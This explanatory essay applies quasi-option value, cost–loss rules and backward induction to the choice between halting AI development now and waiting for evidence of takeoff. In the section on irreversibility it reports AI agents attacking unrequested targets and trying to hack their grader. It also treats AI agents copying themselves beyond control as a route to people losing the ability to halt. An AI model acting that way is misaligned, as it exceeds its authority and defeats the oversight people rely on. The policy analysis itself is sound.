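# Quasi-option value and the choice between halting AI development now and waiting for clearer evidence of takeoff

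## The choice between halting now and waiting for evidence

AI companies now use their own systems for a growing share of the work of building the next ones. If those systems speed up the research enough, progress could begin to accelerate without any increase in staff or hardware, which is called a takeoff. A takeoff might bring cures and wealth years early, but humans might also lose control of AI before anyone has learned to make it safe. The signs of a takeoff are ambiguous so far, so companies and governments have to choose between halting development now and continuing while they watch for better evidence.

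Since the 1970s, economists have studied how the prospect of learning more should affect a choice that nobody can undo, such as clearing a forest. Weather forecasters have long had a simpler rule for when a precaution is worth its cost. Both the economists' work and the forecasters' rule apply to the choice between halting AI development now and waiting for evidence, as long as their terms are defined carefully.

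A halt means that frontier developers stop making more capable models, though they may go on running and studying the models they have. It covers every stage of training because one proposed measure of capability reflects only the first. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a language model compresses text after its first stage of training. Labs would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, where models learn to solve science problems and write code. If regulators measured a halt by loss alone, developers could continue reinforcement learning.

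The choice became a practical one in 2026. In July, nearly 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that society may need "the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), reported a growing consensus that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no lab can risk slowing down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down because AI's ability to build its successors had been advancing drastically faster since about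 the summer. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Takeoff and the signs of it

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give takeoff a precise form under the name "self-sustaining acceleration". Their model has two feedback loops. In the first, past improvements to the algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. Let α be the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises, through the first loop alone, when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Let β be the percentage rise in AI capability from the same 1%, and γ the percentage rise in the pace of discovery from a 1% rise in capability. Progress accelerates by itself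 if

α + βγ > 1.

If the sum is below one, growth slows unless people keep adding researchers and chips. In most industries α alone is well under one because ideas get harder to find, so the case for an AI takeoff depends on the second loop. Full automation of AI research would not guarantee a takeoff, because the sum can stay below one if returns diminish fast or if experiments need more computing power than anyone has.

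Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough calibration. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, takeoff requires each added point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. To estimate the actual return, they took Anthropic engineers' report that Claude, the company's AI model, had made them four times as productive, and spread that gain over the 16 points between the models of February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. The result is about 9% a point, so on this estimate takeoff has not begun. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the actual return lower still.

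They add that the return has probably been rising. If it climbed steadily from zero over those 16 points, an average of 9% would put the latest point at about 17%, past the threshold. If the engineers were only twice as productive, the same climb would end below 9%. The calibration can therefore place AI on either side of the threshold, depending on a self-reported productivity figure and a guess about how the return has changed over time.

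Other signs, including the most direct one, the speed of progress, have similar problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

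Even a real doubling of speed may not be a takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the work that are easy to check and then stalls on the rest. For example, if the code that runs models on chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. A spurt and the first months of a takeoff would look much the same on a chart.

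Evidence about how much AI contributes to AI research comes largely from the researchers themselves. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey on AI use gave little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were poorly framed, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Records of computing use avoid the problem of self-report, but they can be hard to interpret. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work by AI grew 100-fold in six months, but the significance of that growth is unclear without the starting share. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what labs spend this way.

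Revenue figures are public or nearly public. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing at a fairly steady three to four times a year and Anthropic at about ten, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither company grows faster than before.

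Some of the ambiguity comes from secrecy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Publishing that evidence would not have removed all the ambiguity, because METR adds that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, the company's central estimate was just under two, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

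### The one-time rule

The simplest rule for acting on such evidence comes from weather forecasting. If moving a picnic indoors costs 20 and rain would cause a loss of 100 if it stayed outdoors, the organiser should move it when the chance of rain is above 20%. For AI, the event to guard against is the runaway state, in which takeoff is under way and will end in catastrophe unless development halts. The probability of this state is p, the cost of a halt is C, and the loss from the catastrophe is L.

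| | Runaway state | No runaway state |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | C | C |
| Do not halt | L | 0 |

The rule follows in two lines:

Expected cost of halting = C; expected cost of not halting = pL.

Halt if C < pL, that is, if p > C/L.

The fraction C/L is the cost–loss ratio. If the catastrophe would be 50 times as bad as the halt, the ratio is 2%, and halting is the better choice at any probability p above that. The rule can therefore favor a halt even when a runaway state seems unlikely and the signs are still unclear. Ambiguous evidence yields a middling p, which the rule handles like any other value.

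The value of p depends on two separate beliefs: how likely it is that takeoff is under way, and how likely an unhalted takeoff is to end in catastrophe. Someone who puts the first at 50% and the second at 10% has a p of 5%. Most of the signs above bear only on the first belief. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers both, since the company proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs and how it allocates compute, as well as how well people oversee its AI agents. The two likelihoods can differ in practice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

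The rule ignores timing because it treats the choice between halting for good and never halting as a one-time decision. A government that carries on this year can halt next year, and one that halts this year can resume. Better evidence may also arrive in between, which neither C nor L takes into account. The rule can therefore be wrong in both directions. If p is above C/L, it may still be better to carry on for a while, provided the evidence will soon be good and a later halt would work just as well. If p is below C/L, a short halt may still be worthwhile if it sacrifices little and carrying on could remove the chance to halt at all.

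### Two meanings of waiting

In economics, quasi-option value is the extra value that the prospect of learning gives to the more flexible choice. People often summarise the idea as "there is value in waiting", which causes confusion in the AI debate because economists and participants in that debate use "waiting" for opposite policies.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the usual illustration, a forest that its owners can preserve or convert to farmland. They cannot get the forest back once they convert it. If they preserve it for now, they can find out how valuable its species are and still convert it later. Waiting here means postponing the irreversible project, so if AI development takes the place of the conversion to farmland, waiting means halting development.

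In arguments about AI, someone who proposes to "wait for clearer evidence" nearly always means continuing development and postponing a halt. Those who want to buy time mean slowing development. *Pacing the Frontier* discusses buying time in this sense, and Amodei also has a slowdown in mind when he argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Both sides can cite the value of learning, but a quotation from the forest literature does not support a sceptic of halting merely because it contains the word "waiting", which in that literature means postponing development.

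Quasi-option value does not settle the choice for either side. Climate policy is a closer analogy to AI than forest conservation is, and there irreversibility can support either acting or waiting. As the OECD explains, people often argue for postponing emissions controls until the science improves, to avoid sinking resources into measures that may prove unnecessary. But warming continues in the meantime, and some of its damage is permanent. A decision tree therefore has to include both the unrecoverable costs of acting and the irreversible effects of warming. The OECD adds that delay, whichever action is postponed, gains nothing if the uncertainty will never be resolved.

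Naming the policies is safer than using the word. Under "halt first", developers stop now, look at the evidence later, and resume if it is reassuring. Under "carry on and watch", they continue while gathering evidence, and halt later if it is alarming. Unlike the two rows of the table, both policies let developers change course later.

### What each policy can make irreversible

People fear that continuing AI development could cause a catastrophe that no later decision can repair. Amodei's September essay suggests how this could happen. In an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars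 of damage. Societies have recovered from losses of that size, but they might not recover from a swarm they could not shut down.

Loss of control can also come before the catastrophe, and it is a separate loss for this decision because once people can no longer stop development, further evidence is useless to them, however clear. Humans, as well as AI, could cause this. Cunningham and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions. Elites in that position might have little interest in a halt.

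Halting also does permanent harm, because people die during the delay whom AI could have saved. If AI would have produced a cure in 2030 and a halt moves it to 2031, resuming development cannot bring back those who die of the disease in between. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His forecast and his father's death illustrate what is at stake, but they don't provide an estimate of how many people would die because of a year's halt. Other benefits, such as faster economic growth, would mostly be delayed rather than lost.

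A country that halts while another continues may also lose its lead, and resuming will not necessarily restore it. Amodei opposes pausing partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. The weight of this objection depends on who halts, since a halt that bound every serious developer would give up no lead. This is why so many of the 2026 proposals rely on coordination.

A halt may be impossible to lift. Laws tend to outlast the reasons for them, and people also oppose AI for reasons other than takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data center projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. Reassuring evidence about feedback loops will not change the minds of residents who object to a data center next door. A halt could also persist because the evidence needed to lift it never appears.

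The last of these dangers and loss of control both affect the calculation by removing a later choice. If nobody could lift a halt, "halt first" would become the permanent halt in the top row of the table, at the full cost C. If the power to halt were certain to disappear during the first period, "carry on and watch" would become the bottom row. If both were true, the one-time rule would be correct. Its advice needs correcting only to the extent that people can still change course when the evidence arrives.

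## Calculating quasi-option value in a two-stage decision

Two 1974 papers about land showed how the prospect of learning should change an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs reduces its net benefits in certain important cases, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace an unknown value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome.

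The shortcut that Henry criticised was standard practice. Analysts who did not know a forest's future value used its expected value and calculated as if that were certain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that this may seem irrational, but adds that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" had done it anyway.

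Henry's result, known as the irreversibility effect, is that people who expect better information before their next choice should take a less irreversible position today. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) tested whether people behave this way and found strong support for the prediction.

### The forest model

Fisher and Hanemann's *Option Value* (1989) gives a simplified version of the model behind both 1974 papers. A planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a tract of wild land. Land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. The planner knows what each choice would yield in the first period but not in the second. Benefits are proportional to the area developed, so if developing one hectare is worthwhile, developing every hectare is, and the planner develops either the whole tract or none of it.

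Evidence about the second period arrives between the two periods, whatever the planner does in the first. Fisher and Hanemann think this assumption is reasonable for forests, because scientists discover the medicinal properties of a wild plant by studying it, and clearing its habitat would teach them nothing. It is harder to defend for AI, where some evidence may come only from building more capable models.

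Let F be the value of the forest in the second period and D the value of the developed land, and let E stand for an average over what the planner thinks possible. The second period is then worth, on average:

- E[D] if the planner develops at once;
- the larger of E[F] and E[D] if the planner preserves the forest first and then chooses without new evidence;
- E[the larger of F and D] if the planner preserves the forest first and then chooses after learning both values.

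The third amount can never be smaller than the second, because a planner who learns the values can ignore them. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The difference between the two amounts is the quasi-option value of preserving the forest.

Suppose the forest will turn out to be worth either 10 or 0, with equal chances, and the developed land will certainly be worth 6. A planner who expects to learn nothing will develop in the second period and get 6, because the forest is worth only 5 on average. A planner who learns the forest's value will keep it if it is worth 10 and develop otherwise, which yields 8 on average. Learning therefore adds 2 to the value of preserving first, but nothing to the value of developing first, which is 6 in any case. A planner who ignores learning would develop immediately for any gain in the first period, but should do so only if that gain is more than 2.

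*Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) explains this amount as the expected loss in those cases where the planner would undo the development if that were possible. In the example, the planner has a 50% chance of regretting the development and would lose 10 − 6 = 4 in that case, so the expected loss is again 0.5 × 4 = 2.

Fisher and Hanemann also calculate a larger, partly hypothetical case. Researchers had found a perennial wild relative of corn in a remote mountain range in Mexico, and breeders hoped to use it to create a new crop. Fisher and Hanemann assumed that preserving the habitat had a 25% chance of bringing any benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion a year, while developing the habitat had a 90% chance of some benefit and a maximum of $7 billion. Expected future benefits were $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation.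 Preservation still had a quasi-option value of $0.328 billion, so immediate development was justified only if its first-period benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

A halt to AI development resembles an all-or-nothing choice, but a slowdown is more like developing part of the land. Hanemann (1989) warns in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions about option value need modifying when planners can choose any level of development. Graham-Tomasi proves that the main result still holds if the benefits of both development and preservation show diminishing returns: a planner who expects to learn will develop no more in the first period than one who does not, and usually less.

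### A difference between two values of information

Hanemann's article relates option value to the value of information, which is the average gain from having evidence before making a decision. In the forest model, quasi-option value is the value of information given that the planner preserves the forest first. This condition is needed because a planner who has already cleared the forest has no use for information about it.

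The definition takes a more general form in Fisher and Hanemann (1985), *Quasi-Option Value*, a short reply to a critic. They describe quasi-option value as a notional tax on development. A planner who ignores learning misjudges how development compares with preservation, and the tax is exactly large enough to correct the error:

Quasi-option value = advantage of preserving first, with learning − advantage of preserving first, without learning.

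Each advantage is itself a difference between preserving and developing. Rearranging the four terms gives a version that is easier to apply to AI:

Quasi-option value = value of information if the flexible action comes first − value of information if it does not.

The last term is zero for the forest but usually not for AI, because evidence can still help companies that have carried on decide whether to halt. Determining whether the prospect of evidence favors halting first therefore requires comparing the value of the evidence under both policies. It is not enough to show that a halt would give researchers time to learn something useful, or that companies would learn a lot while carrying on.

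### Why a positive value may not settle the choice

Fisher and Hanemann replied in 1985 to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had disputed that quasi-option value is always positive in the forest model. They answered that Freeman had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can easily be negative. Learning can strengthen the case for preserving the forest and never weakens it, but development may still be better by a wide margin. Arrow and Fisher had made the same point in their original paper, where irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, which are then "balanced against costs in the usual way".

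Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives an example. A project costs 1 and will pay either 4 or 0, with equal chances, so starting it today is worth 1 on average. Waiting one period reveals the payoff, but multiplies the project's value by a discount factor. If the factor is 0.9, waiting is worth 1.35, so the investor should wait. If the factor is 0.6, waiting is worth only 0.9, so the investor should start today. The quasi-option value of waiting is still 0.3 in the second case, but that is too small to make up for the delay.

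Economists of investment use a different measure, real option value, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised in a 1994 book. It is the gain from being free to postpone an irreversible commitment, compared with having to decide now or never. One of their examples concerns a factory that costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year. From next year the price will be either $300 or $100 for good, with equal chances, and the interest rate is 10%. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) calculates both measures for this factory:

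| The firm's plan | Average value |
|---|---|
| Build now | $600 |
| Build next year, whatever the price | $545 |
| Wait, and build next year only if the price rises | $773 |

The real option value is $173, because a firm that had to decide now or never would build now and make $600. The quasi-option value is $227, the difference between the value of waiting with new information and the value of waiting without it. These figures are rounded.

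Fisher argued in 1997 that the two measures were equivalent. His proof subtracts the value of the best plan without learning from the value of the best plan with learning, and cancels the first-period terms. They are equal only if postponing is the best plan in both cases. The widget factory does not meet this condition, because a firm that expects to learn nothing should build immediately. Mensink and Requate corrected the result in 2005, and Fisher accepted the correction.

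Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, defines quasi-option value as the value of learning if the decision-maker preserves the ecosystem, and real option value as the net value of preserving it when learning is possible. Postponing is therefore better whenever the real option value is positive, but a positive quasi-option value means only that the prospect of learning strengthens the case for postponing.

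Authors sometimes use the same name for different measures. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the expected value of waiting minus the value of immediate development or permanent preservation, whichever is larger. When waiting is the best choice, this is the same as Dixit and Pindyck's measure, although the name comes from Arrow and Fisher. A reader who sees a claim that "the option value is positive" should therefore check what the author is comparing.

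### The example

In the AI version of the model, continuing AI development takes the place of developing the forest. Unlike clearing land, continuing may be reversible, so the model also needs a closing probability, h, which is the chance that, in the runaway state, people lose the ability to halt during the first period.

The other numbers are illustrative, and the units are arbitrary. The probability of the runaway state is p = 0.10. In that state, a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 unless people halt development in the second period. Halting causes a loss of 4 in the first period and 8 in the second, mostly from forgone progress. The loss from halting is larger in the second period, as it would be if the benefits of AI were growing. If people have lost the ability to halt, they suffer the loss of 100 but not the loss of 8.

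The example assumes that perfect evidence of whether AI is in the runaway state arrives between the two periods, though real evidence will be noisier. It also assumes that the evidence arrives even during a halt and that a halt can end as soon as the evidence is reassuring, neither of which is certain in practice.

If no evidence is coming, halting in both periods costs 4 + 8 = 12. Carrying on in both has an expected cost of 0.10 × 100 = 10, so it is better by 2. Halting first and then resuming without evidence costs 4 + 10 = 14, which is never the best choice. Carrying on first and then halting without evidence costs 8 if the halt works, but with probability 0.10 × h the halt comes too late and the cost is 100 instead. The expected cost is therefore 8 + 0.10 × h × 92 = 8 + 9.2h. This plan has to be included because, in Traeger's definition, a decision-maker who learns nothing still makes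 the best available choice in the second period.

Suppose the evidence does arrive. Under "halt first", developers lose 4 for certain and another 8 only if the evidence confirms a runaway state, so the expected loss is 4 + 0.10 × 8 = 4.8. Under "carry on and watch", they lose nothing in the first period. In the runaway state, they halt and lose 8 if they still can, and lose 100 if they can't, so the expected loss is 0.8 + 9.2h.

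| First period | No evidence, halt in second period | No evidence, carry on in second period | Perfect evidence before second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 12 | 14 | 4.8 |
| Carry on | 8 + 9.2h | 10 | 0.8 + 9.2h |

The value of information under each policy is the lower of the two costs without evidence minus the cost with evidence. If developers halt first, it is 12 − 4.8 = 7.2, because 90% of the time the evidence lets them avoid continuing an unnecessary halt, which would cost 8. A government that had already halted development should be willing to pay up to 7.2 for the evidence.

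If developers carry on first, the value of the evidence depends on h. When h is low, a decision-maker without evidence would halt in the second period as a precaution, and the evidence again saves 7.2 by making most of those halts unnecessary. When h is higher, a late halt without evidence is no longer worth its cost, so the decision-maker would simply carry on. Evidence then helps by prompting a halt in the runaway state, provided a halt is still possible, which is worth 0.10 × (1 − h) × 92, or 9.2 − 9.2h. The value of information is the smaller of these two amounts. Subtracting it from 7.2 gives:

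Quasi-option value of halting = the larger of 0 and 9.2h − 2.

The quasi-option value is zero when h is below about 0.22, because people who carry on can make as much use of the evidence as people who halt. The prospect of learning is then no reason to prefer either policy. Above 0.22, the quasi-option value rises steadily.

| Closing probability h | Value of information if halting first | Value of information if carrying on first | Quasi-option value of halting | Cost of halt first | Cost of carry on and watch |
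|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 | 4.8 | 1.72 |
| 0.3 | 7.2 | 6.44 | 0.76 | 4.8 | 3.56 |
| 0.435 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 10 |

At h = 0.3, the quasi-option value of halting is 0.76, but carrying on still has the lower loss, at 3.56 against 4.8. If the evidence is ignored, the loss from halting is 2 higher than the loss from carrying on, and 0.76 is too small to make up the difference. At h = 0.5, the quasi-option value is 2.6, which is enough to reverse the choice, because halting first has a loss of 4.8 and carrying on has a loss of 5.4. The two policies have equal losses at h = 0.435, where the quasi-option value is 2.

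According to the table, the prospect of evidence strengthens the case for a halt at h = 0.3, but continuing development is still the better choice. The evidence would be very useful under that policy, where it is worth 6.44.

The last row corresponds to the forest example. If h = 1, carrying on in the runaway state is as irreversible as clearing the land, so evidence is worthless to anyone who has carried on, and the quasi-option value is the full 7.2. If the choice in this case were now or never, the better option would be to carry on, at a cost of 10. Being able to halt first and decide later reduces the cost to 4.8, so the real option value is 5.2. This is 2 less than the quasi-option value, which is how much more a permanent halt would cost than carrying on.

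One of Fisher and Hanemann's results about forests can fail when h is below 1. They show that in their model the quasi-option value is at least as large as the value of information in the decision as a whole. At h = 0.5, the evidence lowers the cost of the best plan from 10 to 4.8, so it is worth 5.2 overall, twice the quasi-option value of 2.6. Their result depends on information being worthless after the forest is developed, but here the evidence is still worth 4.6 to people who carry on.

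### A cost–loss rule for losing the ability to halt

The choice between the two policies can be reduced to one inequality. Let C₁ and C₂ be the costs of halting in the first and second periods, and let L be the loss from the catastrophe, which is larger than C₂. With perfect evidence between the periods, the expected costs are:

Halt first: C₁ + pC₂

Carry on and watch: pC₂ + ph(L − C₂)

Both policies include pC₂, the cost of a second-period halt if the runaway state is real, so it cancels out. Halting first is better if C₁ is less than ph(L − C₂), or

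p × h > C₁/(L − C₂).

In the example, the right-hand side is 4/92, or about 4.3%. With p at 10%, halting first is better if h is above 43.5%, as in the table.

This is the forecasters' rule from the picnic example, where the precaution is now a halt in the first period only, at a cost of C₁. The halt protects against reaching the second period in a runaway state with no ability to halt, which has probability p × h. The loss it prevents is L − C₂ rather than L, because people who keep the ability to halt still bear the cost C₂ of using it. Graham-Tomasi's rule for the forest similarly multiplies the probability of regretting the development by the size of the regret.

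The answer therefore depends on more than the probability that takeoff is under way or the probability that it will end in catastrophe. Suppose one person thinks there is a 50% chance of a runaway state, but only a 5% chance that it would remove the ability to halt before the evidence arrives. The product is 2.5%, so this person should carry on and watch. Another person thinks there is only a 6% chance of a runaway state, but an 80% chance that it would remove the ability to halt before the evidence arrives. The product is 4.8%, so this person should halt first, despite thinking a runaway state is much less likely than the first person does.

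The example shows that the one-time rule can be wrong in both directions. A permanent halt brings a loss of 12, so under the rule a halt is justified only if p is above 12%. At p = 10% the rule therefore favors carrying on, although halting first is better if h is 50%. At p = 20% it favors a halt, although carrying on and watching is better if h is 10%, with a loss of 3.44 against 5.6.

Productivity surveys, revenue figures and other signs of takeoff are evidence about p but reveal little about h. The value of h depends, for example, on whether AI agents could copy themselves to computers that nobody controls, or whether the people who benefit from rapid progress could block a halt. Amodei's fear of a persistent botnet is relevant here mainly as a reason to think h is high. Two people who interpret the productivity data the same way can still disagree about halting because they estimate h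 differently.

The closing probability h applies only to the runaway state, so the fact that today's models are easy to switch off is weak evidence about h, unless they would still be easy to switch off during a runaway takeoff. The estimate of h also has to cover the same period as C₁, because comparing the chance of losing control within three months with the cost of a year's halt would bias the result toward continuing development.

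The size of the loss and the cost of the first-period halt matter just as much. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, halting first would be better at any h above about 4%. If the first-period halt cost 8 instead of 4, h would have to be above 87%. Doubling the cost of the second-period halt raises the break-even h only from 43.5% to about 48%. People who disagree about the size of the catastrophe or the cost of a short halt may therefore gain little from modeling learning more carefully until they narrow those disagreements.

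The OECD found only a handful of studies in environmental economics that try to measure quasi-option value. In a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests, uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than more conventional questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In contrast, a survey of 158 people about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa, found that the cost of committing now rather than learning for another year was more than 75% of what they were willing to pay for the improvements.

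The inequality does not include quasi-option value. The OECD cites a textbook by Freeman and colleagues, who call calculating it redundant because comparing the full costs of the two policies already shows which is better. Quasi-option value is still useful for correcting an analysis that left out learning. If a cost-benefit study treats the decision as final and finds that carrying on is better by 2, a quasi-option value of 2.6 would reverse its recommendation, but 0.76 would not.

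## Deciding when forecasts keep improving

In the two-stage calculation, developers received one perfect report between two decisions. Real evidence about takeoff arrives gradually, and each new piece may not settle the question. Anyone who reviews the evidence monthly has to decide each month whether to act or wait for the next figures. Meteorologists have studied this problem for decades, because Friday's forecast for Saturday is usually better than Thursday's, but acting on Friday may cost more.

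### Working backward from the last date

The best decision today depends on later decisions, which will depend on forecasts that have not arrived yet. In backward induction, the planner therefore solves the last decision first. On the last date there is nothing left to wait for, so the one-time cost–loss rule applies. The planner then moves back one date and compares the cost of acting with the expected cost of deciding later, calculated in the first step.

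Wilks's *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* describes the smallest problem of this kind, which has two dates. Protection on the first date doesn't carry over to the second, and bad weather can cause the loss only once. Suppose a fruit crop is worth 100, protecting it from frost costs 20 a night, and the chance of frost is 22% each night.

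1. On the second night, an unprotected crop has an expected loss of 22. Protection costs 20, so the grower protects.
2. If the grower also protects on the first night, the total cost is 20 + 20 = 40.
3. If the grower does not protect on the first night, there is a 22% chance of losing the crop, after which there is nothing left to protect. Otherwise the grower pays 20 the next night. The expected cost is 0.22 × 100 + 0.78 × 20 = 37.6.

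The grower should therefore take the risk on the first night, even though the chance of frost is above the one-time threshold of 20%. A crop that survives the first night will still cost 20 to protect on the second, so saving it is worth only 80. That makes the first night's threshold 20/80, or 25%. The rule for losing the ability to halt AI subtracted C₂ from L for the same reason.

With more dates, the planner repeats the step, but the number of branches soon becomes unmanageable. Dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s, keeps the problem small by recording only the present state and ignoring how it came about. Wilks and a colleague used it in 1998 to plan lettuce irrigation over 62 days. They described each day by six numbers, three for the plants and soil and three for the weather forecasts.

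Multi-date cost–loss models go back to the 1980s. In 1988 Edward Epstein and Allan Murphy extended one of them to cases where one day's weather and forecasts are related to the next day's. A model of AI would need the same feature because successive reviews all concern the same process. For example, if takeoff is under way in March, it is probably still under way in April.

### Cancelling now, later or not at all

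In the frost problem, protection costs the same every night. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) studies a case where the cost of acting rises. An organiser has planned an event for Saturday and receives one forecast on Thursday and a better one on Friday. Cancelling costs *a* on Thursday and *b* on Friday. If the organiser goes ahead and the weather is bad, the loss is *L*. The problem is interesting when *a* < *b* < *L*.

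| | Bad weather | Good weather |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel on Thursday | a | a |
| Wait, then cancel on Friday | b | b |
| Wait, then go ahead | L | 0 |

Friday's decision is the one-time problem again, so the organiser cancels if Friday's chance of bad weather is above b/L. On Thursday the organiser does not know what Friday's forecast will be, but can estimate two things about it:

- q is the chance that Friday's forecast will put the probability of bad weather above b/L, so that the organiser cancels.
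- r is the chance that the weather will be bad if Friday's forecast does not lead the organiser to cancel.

Jewson and colleagues call these "probabilities of probabilities", because both depend on what a later probability might turn out to be. Waiting leads to a cancellation at price b with probability q. Otherwise the event goes ahead, with a chance r of losing L. The organiser should therefore cancel on Thursday if

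a < qb + (1 − q)rL,

which is the same as

q > (a − rL)/(b − rL).

If cancelling costs the same on both days, the right-hand side is 1, and the organiser should always wait. Thursday's chance of bad weather affects the rule only through q and r.

Suppose that cancelling costs 16 on Thursday and 20 on Friday, that the loss is 100, and that Thursday's forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. If Friday's forecast is equally likely to show 50% or 10%, the organiser will cancel in the first case and go ahead in the second. Here q is 0.5, r is 0.10, and waiting costs 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 on average, which is less than the 16 it costs to cancel on Thursday. But if Friday's forecast will show either 35% or 25%, the organiser will cancel either way and pay 20, so it is better to cancel on Thursday. Thursday's forecast is the same in both examples, but the advice differs because in the second, nothing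 the organiser could learn on Friday would change the decision.

An organiser who ignored the next forecast would compare 30% with 16/100 and cancel on Thursday in both cases. Ignoring it can only lead to cancelling too early. Someone who waits can still go ahead whatever Friday's forecast shows, so the expected cost of waiting is at most Thursday's probability times L. Waiting is therefore correct when Thursday's probability is below the one-time rule's threshold, and may still be better when it is above. For AI, the one-time rule can also lead to acting too late, because developers can lift a halt, whereas the organiser cannot revive a cancelled event.

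### Calculating the two probabilities and testing the rule

To find q and r, the organiser needs to know how much forecasts tend to change. Jewson and colleagues show how to calculate this for temperature, assuming that forecast errors are normally distributed and that forecasters have already corrected any known bias. If the errors have standard deviation s₂ in the earlier forecast and s₁ in the later one, the variance of the change between forecasts is s₂² − s₁².

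This formula requires the change to be unrelated to the error remaining on Friday. If the two were related, forecasters could use the change to improve Friday's forecast, and Jewson and colleagues assume they have already done so. They compare this assumption to the efficient market hypothesis, under which traders have already acted on any predictable movement in a stock price. For summer temperatures in Stockholm, they found s₂ = 4.21 and s₁ = 3.79, so the change has a standard deviation of about 1.8 degrees.

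A computer then draws many possible Friday forecasts, centered on Thursday's, and calculates the chance of bad weather under each. The share of draws in which this chance exceeds b/L is q, and the average chance in the remaining draws is r.

Jewson and colleagues first tested the rule on 10,000 sets of artificial forecasts and outcomes. They counted a temperature in the hottest 30% as bad weather, as it might be for an outdoor event that has to be cancelled in a heat wave. They set the loss at 1, varied Friday's price from 0.1 to 0.6, and set Thursday's price between 0% and about 38% below Friday's. They compared the rule with three simpler strategies: always waiting for Friday, always deciding on Thursday, and applying the one-time rule on Thursday and again on Friday.

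None of the simpler strategies beat the full rule, though some matched it when the choice was easy. When cancelling on Thursday was no cheaper than cancelling later, always waiting did just as well as the full rule. When it was much cheaper, both strategies that used Thursday's forecast did about as well. The full rule helped most when cancelling on Thursday, cancelling later and going ahead were all reasonable options.

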